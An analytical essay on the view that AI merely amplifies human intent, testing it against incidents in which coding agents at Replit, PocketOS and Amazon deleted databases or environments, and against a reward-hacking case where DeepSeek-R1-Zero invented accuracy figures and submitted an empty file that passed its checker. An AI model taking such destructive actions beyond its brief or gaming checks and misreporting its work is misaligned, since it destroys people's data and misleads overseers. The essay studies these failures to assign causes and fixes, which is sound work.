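# AI as an amplifier of human intent: how the view affects the analysis of AI incidents

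## The tool framing and what a model-originated failure is

The tool framing is the view that AI is a neutral instrument that amplifies human intent, so any harm traces back to a person's purpose or mistake. It appears in journalism, scholarship and everyday conversation. It matters most after an accident, when somebody has to record what went wrong and decide what to change. The alternative is a model-originated failure, a harm or near miss in which the model's learned behaviour affected the outcome in a way that the request, permissions and setup do not explain.

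An invented case shows how the two competing explanations can both fit the same event. A developer at a small company asks a coding agent to fix a bug on the invoice page. (An agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps.) The agent reads the code, runs the tests and finds that one fails because the customer database has an outdated layout. It deletes the database and creates an empty one with the right layout. The test passes, but the customer records are gone. The developer never mentioned the database. But the developer had started the agent with an administrator's password, and the company had no approval step for destructive commands.

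*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two real events like this. In 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026, an agent running in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS and the backup stored beside it.

One colleague will blame the loss of the invented company's records on the password, another on the missing approval step, and a third on the agent doing something nobody wanted. Each is right about something, which makes it hard to settle on a cause.

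### Three claims in one slogan

People usually state the tool framing in a single sentence. Modern Ghana's opinion piece *Artificial Intelligence Is Neutral — Human Intent Is Not* puts it this way: "Technology amplifies human intent, whether constructive or destructive." Axios' *AI's colossal puppet show* (2023) models its version on the gun-debate slogan: "AI doesn't tell lies. People use AI to tell lies." The framing combines at least three separate claims.

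The causal claim is that the harm came from what some person wanted or got wrong. The moral and legal claim is that only people can be held responsible for it. The practical claim is that the remedy is to correct people and settings through better instructions, better staff training and narrower permissions.

The moral claim is the easiest to defend. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, holds that an agent in the full sense acts with forethought, intention and the capacity to reflect on itself, and that machines currently lack all of these. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, raises the political worry that the more people treat AI systems as moral agents, the more easily the companies that build them can avoid responsibility. Even if both are entirely right, nothing follows about the causal claim. When a car's brakes fail, nobody holds the brakes morally responsible,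 but that doesn't lead anyone to conclude that the driver must have caused the crash. Investigators say that the brakes failed and then ask who made them, who serviced them and who knew about the fault.

Even the standard analogy for neutral tools leaves room for this. An essay that 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities, published on its website compares AI with a knife and puts responsibility on the user, provided that the knife was well designed for its purpose. Otherwise responsibility passes to the designer or manufacturer. That proviso concedes that a tool can have faults of its own. (Philosophers have long argued about whether any technology is neutral, but an investigator can ask what a particular model contributed to a particular loss without settling that.)

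Someone can also accept the practical claim while rejecting the causal one. A person who thinks the failure originated in the model can still think that permissions are the first thing to fix, because narrower permissions would have saved the invented company's database whatever the agent was inclined to do.

### How training produces tendencies nobody wrote down

The causal claim would be almost trivially true if AI models worked like ordinary software, where programmers write each rule and a surprising result means that one of them wrote the wrong rule. But models learn their behaviour through training. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the predictions improve. Then, in reinforcement learning, people or automated graders score the model's outputs, and developers adjust the numbers again to make high-scoring kinds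 of output more likely. Developers choose the scores but don't write rules of behaviour into the model, and training strengthens whatever goes along with a high score, whether or not they wanted it.

A harmless case shows the mechanism clearly. After launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The setting's instructions asked for playful language but did not mention goblins. The researchers then compared training outputs that contained creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The score meant to encourage the Nerdy style unintentionally favoured the versions with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

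The spread of goblin mentions beyond the Nerdy personality bears more directly on accidents. The company applied the score only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblin mentions rose in nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI attributes the spread to transfer inside the model and describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's outputs as training material. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. Goblin mentions still increased again in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting but had begun training before anyone found the cause.

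Users of GPT-5.5 who got unrequested goblins had not chosen a whimsical setting or misconfigured anything. An investigator committed to the tool framing would look for someone who wanted goblins or made a configuration mistake, but no such person existed. The people who designed the reward that produced the goblins did not foresee this side effect. They are relevant to the question of responsibility, but the goblins did not amplify anything they intended.

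This is one company's account of one verbal tic, so it doesn't show how often training produces dangerous habits. But a dangerous habit could develop in the same way. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on thousands of exercises, scores it by whether the tests pass, and uses practice databases that contain nothing of value. Deleting and rebuilding a database is then a quick way to get a good score, and losing the data never lowers that score. The agent in the invented case may have learned that habit in training and repeated it at a company where the data were real.

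### Misuse, operator error, misalignment, reward hacking

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. If a resentful employee had told the agent to wipe the database, the loss would be misuse, and the tool framing would describe it well. Operator error is a mistake by the people who configure, authorize or supervise a system, such as handing out the administrator's password.

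Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the word more narrowly, for cases where the system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent. It classes cases where the system did not know what its actions would lead to as mistakes. The paper deliberately defines knowing broadly enough to include even a learned "instinctive" bias, so the line between the two categories is less sharp than it sounds. The distinction matters more for choosing a defence than for deciding where a failure began. An agent might delete a database because it habitually cuts corners or because it misjudged what the database held. Either can be a model-originated failure, because in both cases the agent contributed something of its own.

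Reward hacking means earning a high score in training or testing by a route the designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as maximising a proxy reward while bypassing or degrading the objective the proxy stood for. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero was asked to build a small prediction system in five steps and report its accuracy. The model read the program that checked submissions and worked out that it never opened the file containing the finished system. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file, which passed every automatic check. Its written reasoning described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints." The checker's bad design was a human mistake, but the model had been asked for a working system.

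Real events often fit several of these terms at once. Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas can overlap and do not cover every risk. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of more than 200 incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also found that several mechanisms can operate together, and that intent is a spectrum with negligence and recklessness in the middle. The deletion in the invented example is operator error and quite possibly also a model-originated failure.

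### What it means for a model to have a goal

Discussing a model's tendencies can easily lead to talk of what it "wants", and critics of that language have a point. But "goal" can also be used in a thin sense, to mean a pattern of behaviour that persists across setups, without any claim about consciousness or feeling.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises the usual behavioural definition of goal-directedness, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming the goal predicts its behaviour well. By this definition, a mouse that keeps turning towards the cheese, wherever the cheese is in the maze, has the goal of reaching it, unlike a mouse that wanders at random. Some philosophers think that desires in general amount to little more than this. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses dispositional accounts, which ascribe desires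 according to how a system is disposed to act across many circumstances.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a language model a test similar to the mouse's. They had it navigate grid mazes to a marked square, then rotated the mazes, mirrored them, and swapped start and finish. Performance did not change significantly, so the model's behaviour followed the target rather than the layout. They also placed a key in mazes that had no door to unlock. The model collected the useless key in 17% of runs, though nobody had asked it to, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. On a very small scale, the model was drawn to something for reasons the task does not explain.

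Rajcic and Søgaard object that goals in this sense have no objective measure, because the same behaviour fits many descriptions. A mouse going after a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Deleting the database likewise fits the goals of making the test pass, starting from a clean state and finishing quickly. This would be a serious problem for anyone trying to identify the agent's one true aim. But an accident investigator can settle for finding out whether deletions keep happening when the wording of the request and the layout of the files change, and whether they become rarer when a different model gets the same job.

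### The but-for test, twice

That second question is a but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened if one factor had been different. Epidemiologists, who study harms with many causes, use nearly the same idea. *Sufficient component cause simulations*, a paper on teaching epidemiology, quotes a definition of a cause as a condition that was necessary for the disease at the moment it occurred, with other conditions fixed.

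For an AI accident it is worth running the test at least twice. In the first run the investigator keeps the request, the password and the missing approval step as they were and changes the model. In the second, the model stays and the setup changes. Suppose that the invented company could repeat the job many times under each arrangement, and that the database disappeared this often:

| | Loose permissions | Tight permissions |
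|---|---|---|
| Careless model | 20% of runs | 0% |
| Careful model | 1% of runs | 0% |

The accident happened in the top left cell, where the deletion rate is 20%. Replacing the careless model with the careful one cuts the rate to 1%, which removes 95% of the harm. Tightening the permissions instead cuts it to 0%, which removes all of the harm.

Those figures add up to 195%, so they can't be shares of the blame. Of 100 runs with the careless model and loose permissions, 20 end in a deletion. If the careful model slips only where the careless one would have slipped too, 19 of those deletions needed both the careless model and the loose permissions. Changing either one would have prevented them, so they count toward both figures. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) makes the same point about disease. Fractions calculated for one risk factor at a time will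 usually sum to more than 100%, since a heart attack attributable to high blood pressure is often attributable to high cholesterol as well. Levine also calls it meaningless to try to partition causality among forces that act together.

The shares can still be made to add up to 100% by averaging over the order of the changes. If the model is changed first, that change accounts for 19 percentage points, leaving 1 for the permissions. If the permissions are changed first, that change accounts for all 20, leaving none for the model. Averaging the two orders attributes 47.5% of the harm to the model and 52.5% to the permissions. These shares add up to 100% only because of the averaging rule, and neither predicts the effect of changing the model or the permissions.

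A fraction of 100% is also no more useful than one of 95%. Levine notes that one could report 100% for breast cancer by treating age over 15 as the risk factor, which would explain nothing. Similarly, the company would have lost no data if it had kept no database. "Tight permissions" may also block fixes the company needs, if some of the bugs are in the database itself.

The result of the first test depends on which model the investigator substitutes. Every deletion counts as the model's doing if the substitute is an imaginary flawless model, and none does if it is equally careless. A sensible substitute is a model of similar skill that can do the job as requested. Even that comparison fails if all the available models share the same bad habit, because swapping them changes nothing even though the habit is learned. The investigator then needs other evidence, such as the training records that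 revealed the goblins.

A single rerun is also weak evidence. Even if the careful model does the job once without incident, the careless model would have done the same four times out of five. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that counterfactual reasoning tests an attribution but does not prove it.

Real results are less tidy than the invented table, but they show the same pattern. When Qu and colleagues gave agents harmless tasks, the rate at which the same model overstepped its brief ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness (the software, instructions and permissions that surround a model and let it act). Within a single harness, the rates for different models differed by up to 15.9 percentage points.

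### True, and still misleading

The philosopher J. L. Mackie, quoted in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, described a cause of this kind as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. Tuberculosis, for example, requires the bacterium, but infection alone does not produce the disease. In the invented case, neither the careless model nor the loose permissions were enough alone to cause the harm. Tight permissions would have stopped the model, and most runs under the loose permissions ended well.

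So an investigator who writes "the cause was excessive permissions" is right, but readers take "the cause" to mean that the other factors were in order, and they fix only the permissions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that the cause a review assigns can determine whether an engineer rewrites a prompt, repairs a tool connection or retrains a model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives examples of misdirected repair. Operators may retrain a model when they should have isolated a corrupted memory store, or blame a user's instruction when the decisive input was untrustworthy data from a tool.

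Either single-cause report leaves some of the risk in place. If the company blames permissions and tightens them, it never loses a database this way again and considers the matter closed. But the model's developer never hears about the failure, and every other customer with loose permissions still faces a 20% risk. If the company blames the model and replaces it, the rate falls to 1%. At a hundred jobs a week, that is still about one lost database a week, because the password was left as it was.

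The two errors may not be equally likely. A company can easily read its own permission settings but usually cannot look inside a model it rents. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) works through a scenario in which a regulator without access to the model can show that harmful behaviour is systematic, but cannot independently separate causes in the model from causes in its input. People tend to find causes where they can look, which would bias operators' reports towards operator error even if nobody involved believed in the tool framing.

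None of this settles who is responsible for the loss. Being a but-for cause is not enough to make somebody responsible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a checker nobody assigned to look for a certain error should not become responsible for it merely because it could have caught it. A person can also be responsible for a failure that began in a model. The company chose the password, the model's developer chose the scores and the tests, and either might have foreseen the result. In some cases perhaps nobody could have, which leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems no person can fairly be held responsible.

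Wasserziehr's worry that companies will hide behind their machines applies strongly to a report that concludes only that "the AI went rogue." It applies much less to a report that identifies a learned tendency, because such tendencies come from training and someone is responsible for that training. In the invented case, the finding that would place the least blame on the model's developer is that the customer chose a bad password.

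## Whether technology is neutral: the philosophical argument

The neutrality thesis is the claim that technology is morally neither good nor bad, and that only people's uses of it are. Most people know it from the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people." The philosopher Boaz Miller reports in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that philosophers of technology now widely reject the thesis, while engineers and the general public still take it for granted. Explicit defences are rare, but the philosopher Heyndels names one clear exception, Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014).

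The neutrality thesis is about values, while the tool framing includes a claim about causes, and either can be true when the other is false. A device can be morally neutral and still cause a harm that its user never wanted, as the failed brakes did. A critic might also prove that a device carries values, but if those values are its designer's, the harm still traces back to a person's purpose. So an argument against neutrality can succeed without showing that a device can originate a harm. It may only show that devices shape what people choose to do.

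### Pitt's defence

Pitt holds that technological artifacts do not contain values. As Miller reconstructs the argument, an artifact contains a value in a non-trivial sense only if somebody can find it there by looking, and nobody can. Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act, and steel and concrete don't endorse anything. The blueprint of a highway overpass gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt asks on what principle anyone could call the height a human value and the depth just a measurement.

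Pitt accepts that engineers make value judgements. Miller gives the example of choosing between a proven method of casting a concrete ceiling and a cheaper new method. How much evidence the engineers demand before trusting the new method depends on how they weigh safety against cost, and the finished ceiling reflects that choice. But every human decision reflects what somebody cared about, so if that is all it means for a ceiling to have values, Pitt thinks the claim is true but uninteresting.

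Pitt also worries that people who deny neutrality will blame technology for their own actions. "Machines don't make you do anything," Pitt writes; a person chooses to use the machine to commit the act. This fits a shooting well, because the shooter chose the act that the gun carried out. It fits the invented database deletion badly, because the developer chose to use a coding agent to fix a bug, not to delete a database. Pitt's argument covers misuse, but not cases where the machine does something the person didn't choose.

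### The law of amplification

The claim that technology *amplifies* what people intend has a more empirical background. The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama co-founded Microsoft Research India in 2004 and in five years there took part in more than 50 projects that used technology to try to improve the lives of the poor. In an interview about his book *Geek Heresy*, he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that few of them had made a real difference. Projects succeeded when the organisation running them was competent and committed, and failed when it was dysfunctional, however good the technology was.

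Toyama calls the general principle the law of amplification. LIRNEasia's *Can telecenters and OLPC end poverty* (2010) quotes an early version, in which technology is "only a magnifier of human intent and capacity." *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (Toyama, 2011) gives the fullest argument and contrasts the law with the belief that technology adds a fixed benefit wherever people use it.

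Suppose a strong school achieves 10 units of learning a year and a weak one achieves 2. If a computer lab adds 5 units to each, the scores become 15 and 7, and the gap stays at 8. If the lab doubles each school's learning, the scores become 20 and 4, and the gap grows to 16. A corrupt government office would have a negative score, so doubling it would make the office worse.

Toyama describes three ways this happens. First, richer people have better access to technology, and companies design for them. Second, they have more capacity to use it. Toyama imagines giving a university researcher and a very poor farmer the same connected computer and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more, and since the computers are identical, the difference must come from the people. Third, people differ in what they want from a machine. When a village gets a computer, young men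 mostly use it for games, films and adult content.

The best-studied evidence comes from telecenters, which are internet cafés that governments, charities and companies set up in poor communities to speed their development. At one in southern India, a farmer saved an okra crop worth over a hundred dollars after consulting an agricultural expert by video. Supporters hoped for distance education and telemedicine, and one paper suggested that telecenters could double village incomes. But most could not cover their running costs, estimated at more than $100 a month, and many closed within months or a few years. The best predictor of success was a capable, motivated person who cared about the place. Schools followed a similar pattern. Toyama cites the education researcher Mark Warschauer, who found that computers could help well-run schools with strong teachers but had no effect or a negative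 one in schools that struggled with the basics.

Toyama admits that the telecenter research is limited in rigour and scale. *Affirmative Action Engineering*, a reply in the magazine Boston Review, points out that far more projects fail than succeed even in Silicon Valley, so a high failure rate in India proves less than it seems to. That weakens the argument from the number of failures, but not the comparison between strong and weak institutions.

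For an accident investigator, the larger limitation is that Toyama holds the technology fixed and varies the people. This is one half of the but-for test, and it can only reveal differences between people. To find what a machine contributes, an investigator has to keep the people the same and change the machine. Toyama had little reason to do this, because the puzzle was why the same computers succeeded in one village and failed in the next. The law also extends well beyond machines, and is at least as much a theory of institutions as of technology. In the interview, Toyama applies it to microfinance, where good entrepreneurs build businesses with their loans and the poorest borrowers often end up with nothing.

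The multiplication makes the testable prediction that an amplifier should never produce something nobody intended to any degree, because zero times anything is zero. Yet GPT-5.5 users got goblins they had no wish for. And if competent, well-meaning people ask for something sensible and the machine does serious damage instead, amplification is the wrong description of what happened. Toyama leaves room for this by asking at the end of the paper whether the idea of amplification needs adjustment.

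Toyama also distinguishes cause from blame more carefully than many who now use the slogan. He explains failures by what villagers can do and want to do, but says explicitly that this does not mean they are at fault. If anything deserves blame, he writes, it is historical circumstances, social structures and the world's failure to invest in education.

### Bridges, benches and cameras

Winner (1980) makes the classic attack on neutrality in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, arguing that machines and structures can embody "specific forms of power and authority." Sometimes the design of a device settles a dispute within a community. Other technologies require, or at least suit, a particular political arrangement. Winner's example is the atom bomb, which needs a strict chain of command.

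Winner's most famous example is the parkways of Long Island. He says the planner Robert Moses deliberately built the overpasses too low for buses, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Historians have disputed the story, but Miller treats it as true for the sake of argument.

If the story is true, the bridges were not neutral, because Moses intended them to obstruct buses. A bus company that encounters them today faces an obstacle that no current driver or road engineer intended, but which still serves Moses's purpose decades later. Winner therefore gives a good reason to look past the user to the designer, but no reason to think that the harm began anywhere other than in a person's mind. His atom bomb example gives no such reason either, since the bomb requires people to organise themselves in a certain way.

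Miller replies to Pitt that a value can be present without being easy to see. Moses's method worked because hardly anyone noticed it, whereas an open ban would have met opposition. Miller defines a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether objects can carry one. He proposes that an artifact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. A city bench with high bars between the seats meets these conditions because the bars stop homeless people from sleeping on it.

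Miller replies to Pitt's charge of triviality that values last longer in objects than in people's decisions. Attitudes to race in America changed enormously after Moses, but the overpasses stayed low. The same can happen with software. Organisations keep old programs running long after the people who wrote them have left, partly because nobody remaining knows what every line is for.

Miller's test is to look for a reason behind a feature, and that reason will usually be somebody's purpose. A behavior that a model picked up in training may have no reason behind it, and the test would miss it. Another of Miller's examples is much closer to a model-originated failure. In a widely watched video from 2009, a Hewlett-Packard camera follows a white woman's face as she moves but fails to follow a Black man's. Neither person had done anything wrong. If a different camera had followed both faces in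 the same room, the difference would be in the product.

Miller suggests that such failures may reveal the makers' tacit judgements about whose needs matter. That could be right, and it affects who should be held responsible for the camera. But a tacit judgement is a much weaker form of intent than Moses's plan. The engineers may just not have tested the camera on enough dark-skinned faces. Counting every assumption and omission as "human intent" makes the tool framing impossible to refute, since people made every artifact. It also makes the framing useless to an investigator, who needs to know whether to examine the customer's settings or the manufacturer's product.

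### The person with the gun

Toyama thinks both sides of the argument about guns have a point. Violence requires intent, as the slogan implies, but guns make violence easier and so magnify the harm done by hostile impulses. The French sociologist Bruno Latour went further in *On Technical Mediation* (1994), rejecting both "guns kill people" and "people kill people". For Latour, a person holding a gun is a new actor, different from either the person or the gun alone. Someone who set out only to frighten or injure an enemy may end up killing once they have a gun in hand. Their goal has changed, so Latour would divide responsibility for the action among everything involved in it.

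The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek develops a related view, mediation theory, which holds that technology stands between people and the world and helps to shape both, as well as extending what people can already do. In a passage that Miller quotes, Verbeek writes that a gun makes its holder a potential gunman and the adversary a potential victim, and he locates agency "in the assembly of both" gun and shooter.

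Miller is sympathetic but doubts that an appeal to experience is enough to support the argument. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, remembered that carrying a gun as a teenager felt like becoming a superhero, and that he knew he would eventually pull the trigger. The effect of the gun depended heavily on who held it and where, as one would expect from Toyama's law.

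Even if Latour and Verbeek are right, the gun has its effect through a person. It changes what the holder can do, and perhaps what the holder wants, but the holder still pulls the trigger. In Miller's own examples of technology that makes people do things, a wall makes residents walk around it, and an uncomfortable toilet seat at work sends employees back to their desks sooner. All of these examples show technology shaping human choices, rather than a device taking a step that nobody chose.

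The idea of a joint actor fits most of the invented deletions, which needed both the careless model and the loose permissions. But an investigator who concludes only that the assembly caused a deletion cannot tell the company what to change. Someone still has to swap the parts one at a time to see whether the deletion would still happen.

### Learning machines and the responsibility gap

Learning changes the argument because a machine that learns can do something that neither its user nor its designer chose. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for what a machine does while it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. If a candle burns down a house because the owner left it near a curtain, the owner is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. The rule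 is based on control, which the operator has because they can learn from the instructions what to expect.

Matthias then imagines a Mars rover that learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores an image of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose later routes. One day it drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sensible and correctly written, and that the decision depended on experience the rover gathered on Mars. In another case, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around an apartment without being told to, and injures a child.

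Matthias argues that a responsibility gap arises when people train machines instead of writing out their rules. An error in a written rule is the programmer's, and somebody can find it and fix it. The makers of a neural network cannot read what it has learned, so they can only test it and watch what it does. With reinforcement learning, they even have to permit some errors, or the machine would never improve. Matthias concludes that some faulty behaviour "must be attributed to the machine itself," and that nobody can justly be held responsible for it because nobody had enough control over it.

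The first half of that conclusion is a claim about cause. It explains how harm can start in the machine's behaviour, which the examples of bridges and guns did not. The second half is about responsibility and needs the extra premise that a person is responsible for a particular act only if they can predict or control it. Most replies to Matthias attack this premise.

Matthias suggests in his footnotes that a manufacturer who could not have prevented a particular elevator from stranding an executive on the 34th floor might still be responsible for selling that kind of elevator without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate question, but it may be the one that matters. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, note that investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace every step of a failure, yet people in those industries still answer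 for decisions about design, deployment and oversight.

The disagreement is largely about whether statistical knowledge is enough to make someone responsible. Matthias says it isn't, because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance does not rule out an error, and so does not help to assign responsibility for one. This seems too strict. A drug company cannot predict which patient will suffer liver damage, but people reasonably expect it to measure the rate and warn doctors. A developer whose tests show an agent deleting databases in 20% of runs knows enough to be responsible for releasing it, even without knowing whose database it will delete. The responsibility gap is also narrower when a developer finishes most of a model's training before release, because the developer can test the result first. Nobody could do that with Matthias's rover, which learned on Mars.

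That still leaves behaviour that no reasonable test would have revealed. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that "responsibility" covers several things, and one can be missing while others remain. Perhaps nobody deserves punishment, but a company still owes the public an explanation and its engineers still have a duty to prevent a repeat. Filling every gap by blaming whoever was closest to the system can be unjust. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

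### Whether artifacts act

Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine can act at all. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), define agency without requiring a mind. A system is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it behaves. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. They call such a system accountable, meaning that it is the source of the harm, but not responsible, which would require intentions. In their view, the appropriate response to a harmful artificial agent is to modify, disconnect or delete it.

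In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), Deborah Johnson argues that computers are not moral agents because action begins with an intention to act, and computers have no such mental states. But Johnson doesn't think computers are neutral, because designers build purposes into them. When someone uses a computer, in Johnson's view, the designer, the machine and the user all contribute to the result.

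Much of this dispute is about how much the word "agent" should imply. Both sides accept that a machine contributes to what happens, and neither wants to put it on trial. They differ more on learned behaviour. Johnson's account works best when the machine does what its designer built it to do, and it is harder to apply to goblins that no designer wanted. Floridi and Sanders can call the model the source of the goblins without further explanation. But a company's lawyer could easily use their term "accountable" to suggest that nobody else has to answer for what happened.

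### The case for keeping the word "tool"

Current defenders of the word "tool" have this danger in mind. Margaryan, writing for the Oxford Internet Institute, responds to the historian Yuval Harari's statement that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan thinks this view takes agency away from individuals and appears to give it to machines, when the power actually goes to those who design and control them. Margaryan also objects to calling AI a collaborator, because collaboration requires partners with comparable moral standing. The essay's main claim is that AI should remain under human control and serve human purposes. Since this is a claim about how AI should be used, one can accept it and still find that a system did something nobody directed in a particular case.

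Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also describe AI as a tool that people can and should control. They allow that a system may take commands too literally or lack common sense, but they expect such a system to fail early trials, because companies will test AI on less important tasks before giving it power over important ones. This reasonably describes how careful organisations behave, but the agents that destroyed data at Replit and PocketOS had reached important databases. Normal technology also has defects, so treating AI like cars or medicines would mean investigating the product as well as the person using it.

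Defenders of the tool view can point out that many failures blamed on AI have human causes, but a large number do involve the technology itself. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) started from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies compiled with the help of journalists. It kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology was presented as AI or data-driven and its own failure caused the reported harm. These figures can't show what share of AI harms the technology caused, because the paper also excluded cases for not involving AI, and journalists do not report a random sample. Not every such failure comes from learned behaviour, either. Still, product failure is common enough to be worth checking for before blaming the user.

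The strongest reason to keep the word "tool" is Wasserziehr's worry that describing AI as an agent helps companies escape blame. Killoran and Park warn that treating AI as responsible makes "autonomous decision-making" a defence, though a California statute had already ruled that defence out. They still see value in the public's habit of blaming AI. A complaint such as "I couldn't change what it decided" is poor evidence that a machine is morally guilty, but useful evidence that somebody designed the system so that a person couldn't intervene.

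Their leading example shows that companies can also use the opposite defence, that the AI was just a tool. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that they say denied necessary care. They allege that the company knew of a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It said that human reviewers decided every case and that nH Predict was only a guide, not an autonomous decision-maker.

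Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, find the same move in how AI companies talk about their customers. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling the US Senate that the company wants to trust adult users "to be responsible with the tool." They also cite ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice is accurate, but Maitra and colleagues argue that leaving the checking to users draws attention away from how the company designed the product. Miller makes the same reply to Pitt about weapons companies, which disclaim the consequences of their products by saying they only supply neutral tools.

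A company can avoid blame by describing its AI system either as an agent that acted alone or as a tool that the customer was using.

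## The AWS outage that Amazon called user error

In December 2025, customers in part of mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows companies what they spend on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. Two months later the Financial Times reported that Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells, had taken the service down by deleting the system it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error. The outage did little damage, but it is a good test of the tool framing because Amazon made the agent, employed the engineer using it and ran the service. Amazon therefore held all the evidence and had an interest in whether the agent or the engineer was blamed.

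### What Amazon confirmed

The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people for its account of the outage. As The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises it, engineers let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December, and the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment." (An environment is the servers, settings and stored data that a service runs on.) The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, never published it.

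Amazon responded on 20 February 2026 with a public statement attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." It said the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action." The company had already told the Financial Times that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue," according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

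| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Kiro's part | Deleted and recreated the environment | AI tools were involved by "coincidence" |
| Permissions | Kiro had the same ones as the engineer | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Approval | Nobody else had to approve the change | Peer review became mandatory afterwards |
| Second incident | Involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer | Happened outside AWS |

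The deletion matters most, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it. In the same statement, Amazon called another of the newspaper's claims "entirely false," so it could easily have denied the deletion too. Its silence makes the sources' account more believable but doesn't prove it.

Amazon did deny that a second incident had affected AWS. Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times about a disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable." An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event took place elsewhere within Amazon. Both accounts agree that a second disruption happened but differ on where. Neither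 explains what the tool did, so the incident doesn't help in working out causes.

An earlier problem with Amazon Q fits the tool framing much better. In 2025, a malicious prompt appeared in Q's extension for a popular code editor, and AWS traced the breach to a wrongly scoped access token. The danger came from whoever wrote the prompt and from the misconfigured token, so we can explain it without referring to anything the model had learned.

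### "Any developer tool or manual action"

Amazon's argument has a strong precedent in an earlier AWS outage that involved no AI. In February 2017, an employee entered one input to a maintenance command incorrectly and removed more servers than intended. The mistake disabled S3, the company's storage service, for more than four hours and disrupted thousands of websites. ThinkReliability's *The $150 Million Human Error?* cites an estimate of over $150 million in economic damage. The harm was far greater than anything reported about Kiro.

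Some outsiders also agree with Amazon about access. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not," nobody should have that much access to a live system without peer review.

But that a person could have caused the same outage doesn't show what caused this one. Access controls determine what a person or program can delete, not whether they delete it. If an engineer had deleted the environment by hand, investigators would have wanted to know why, and they can ask the same about Kiro. In its 2017 public explanation, Amazon described the mistyped command. In its statement about Kiro, it describes the misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account) but not the action that took the service down.

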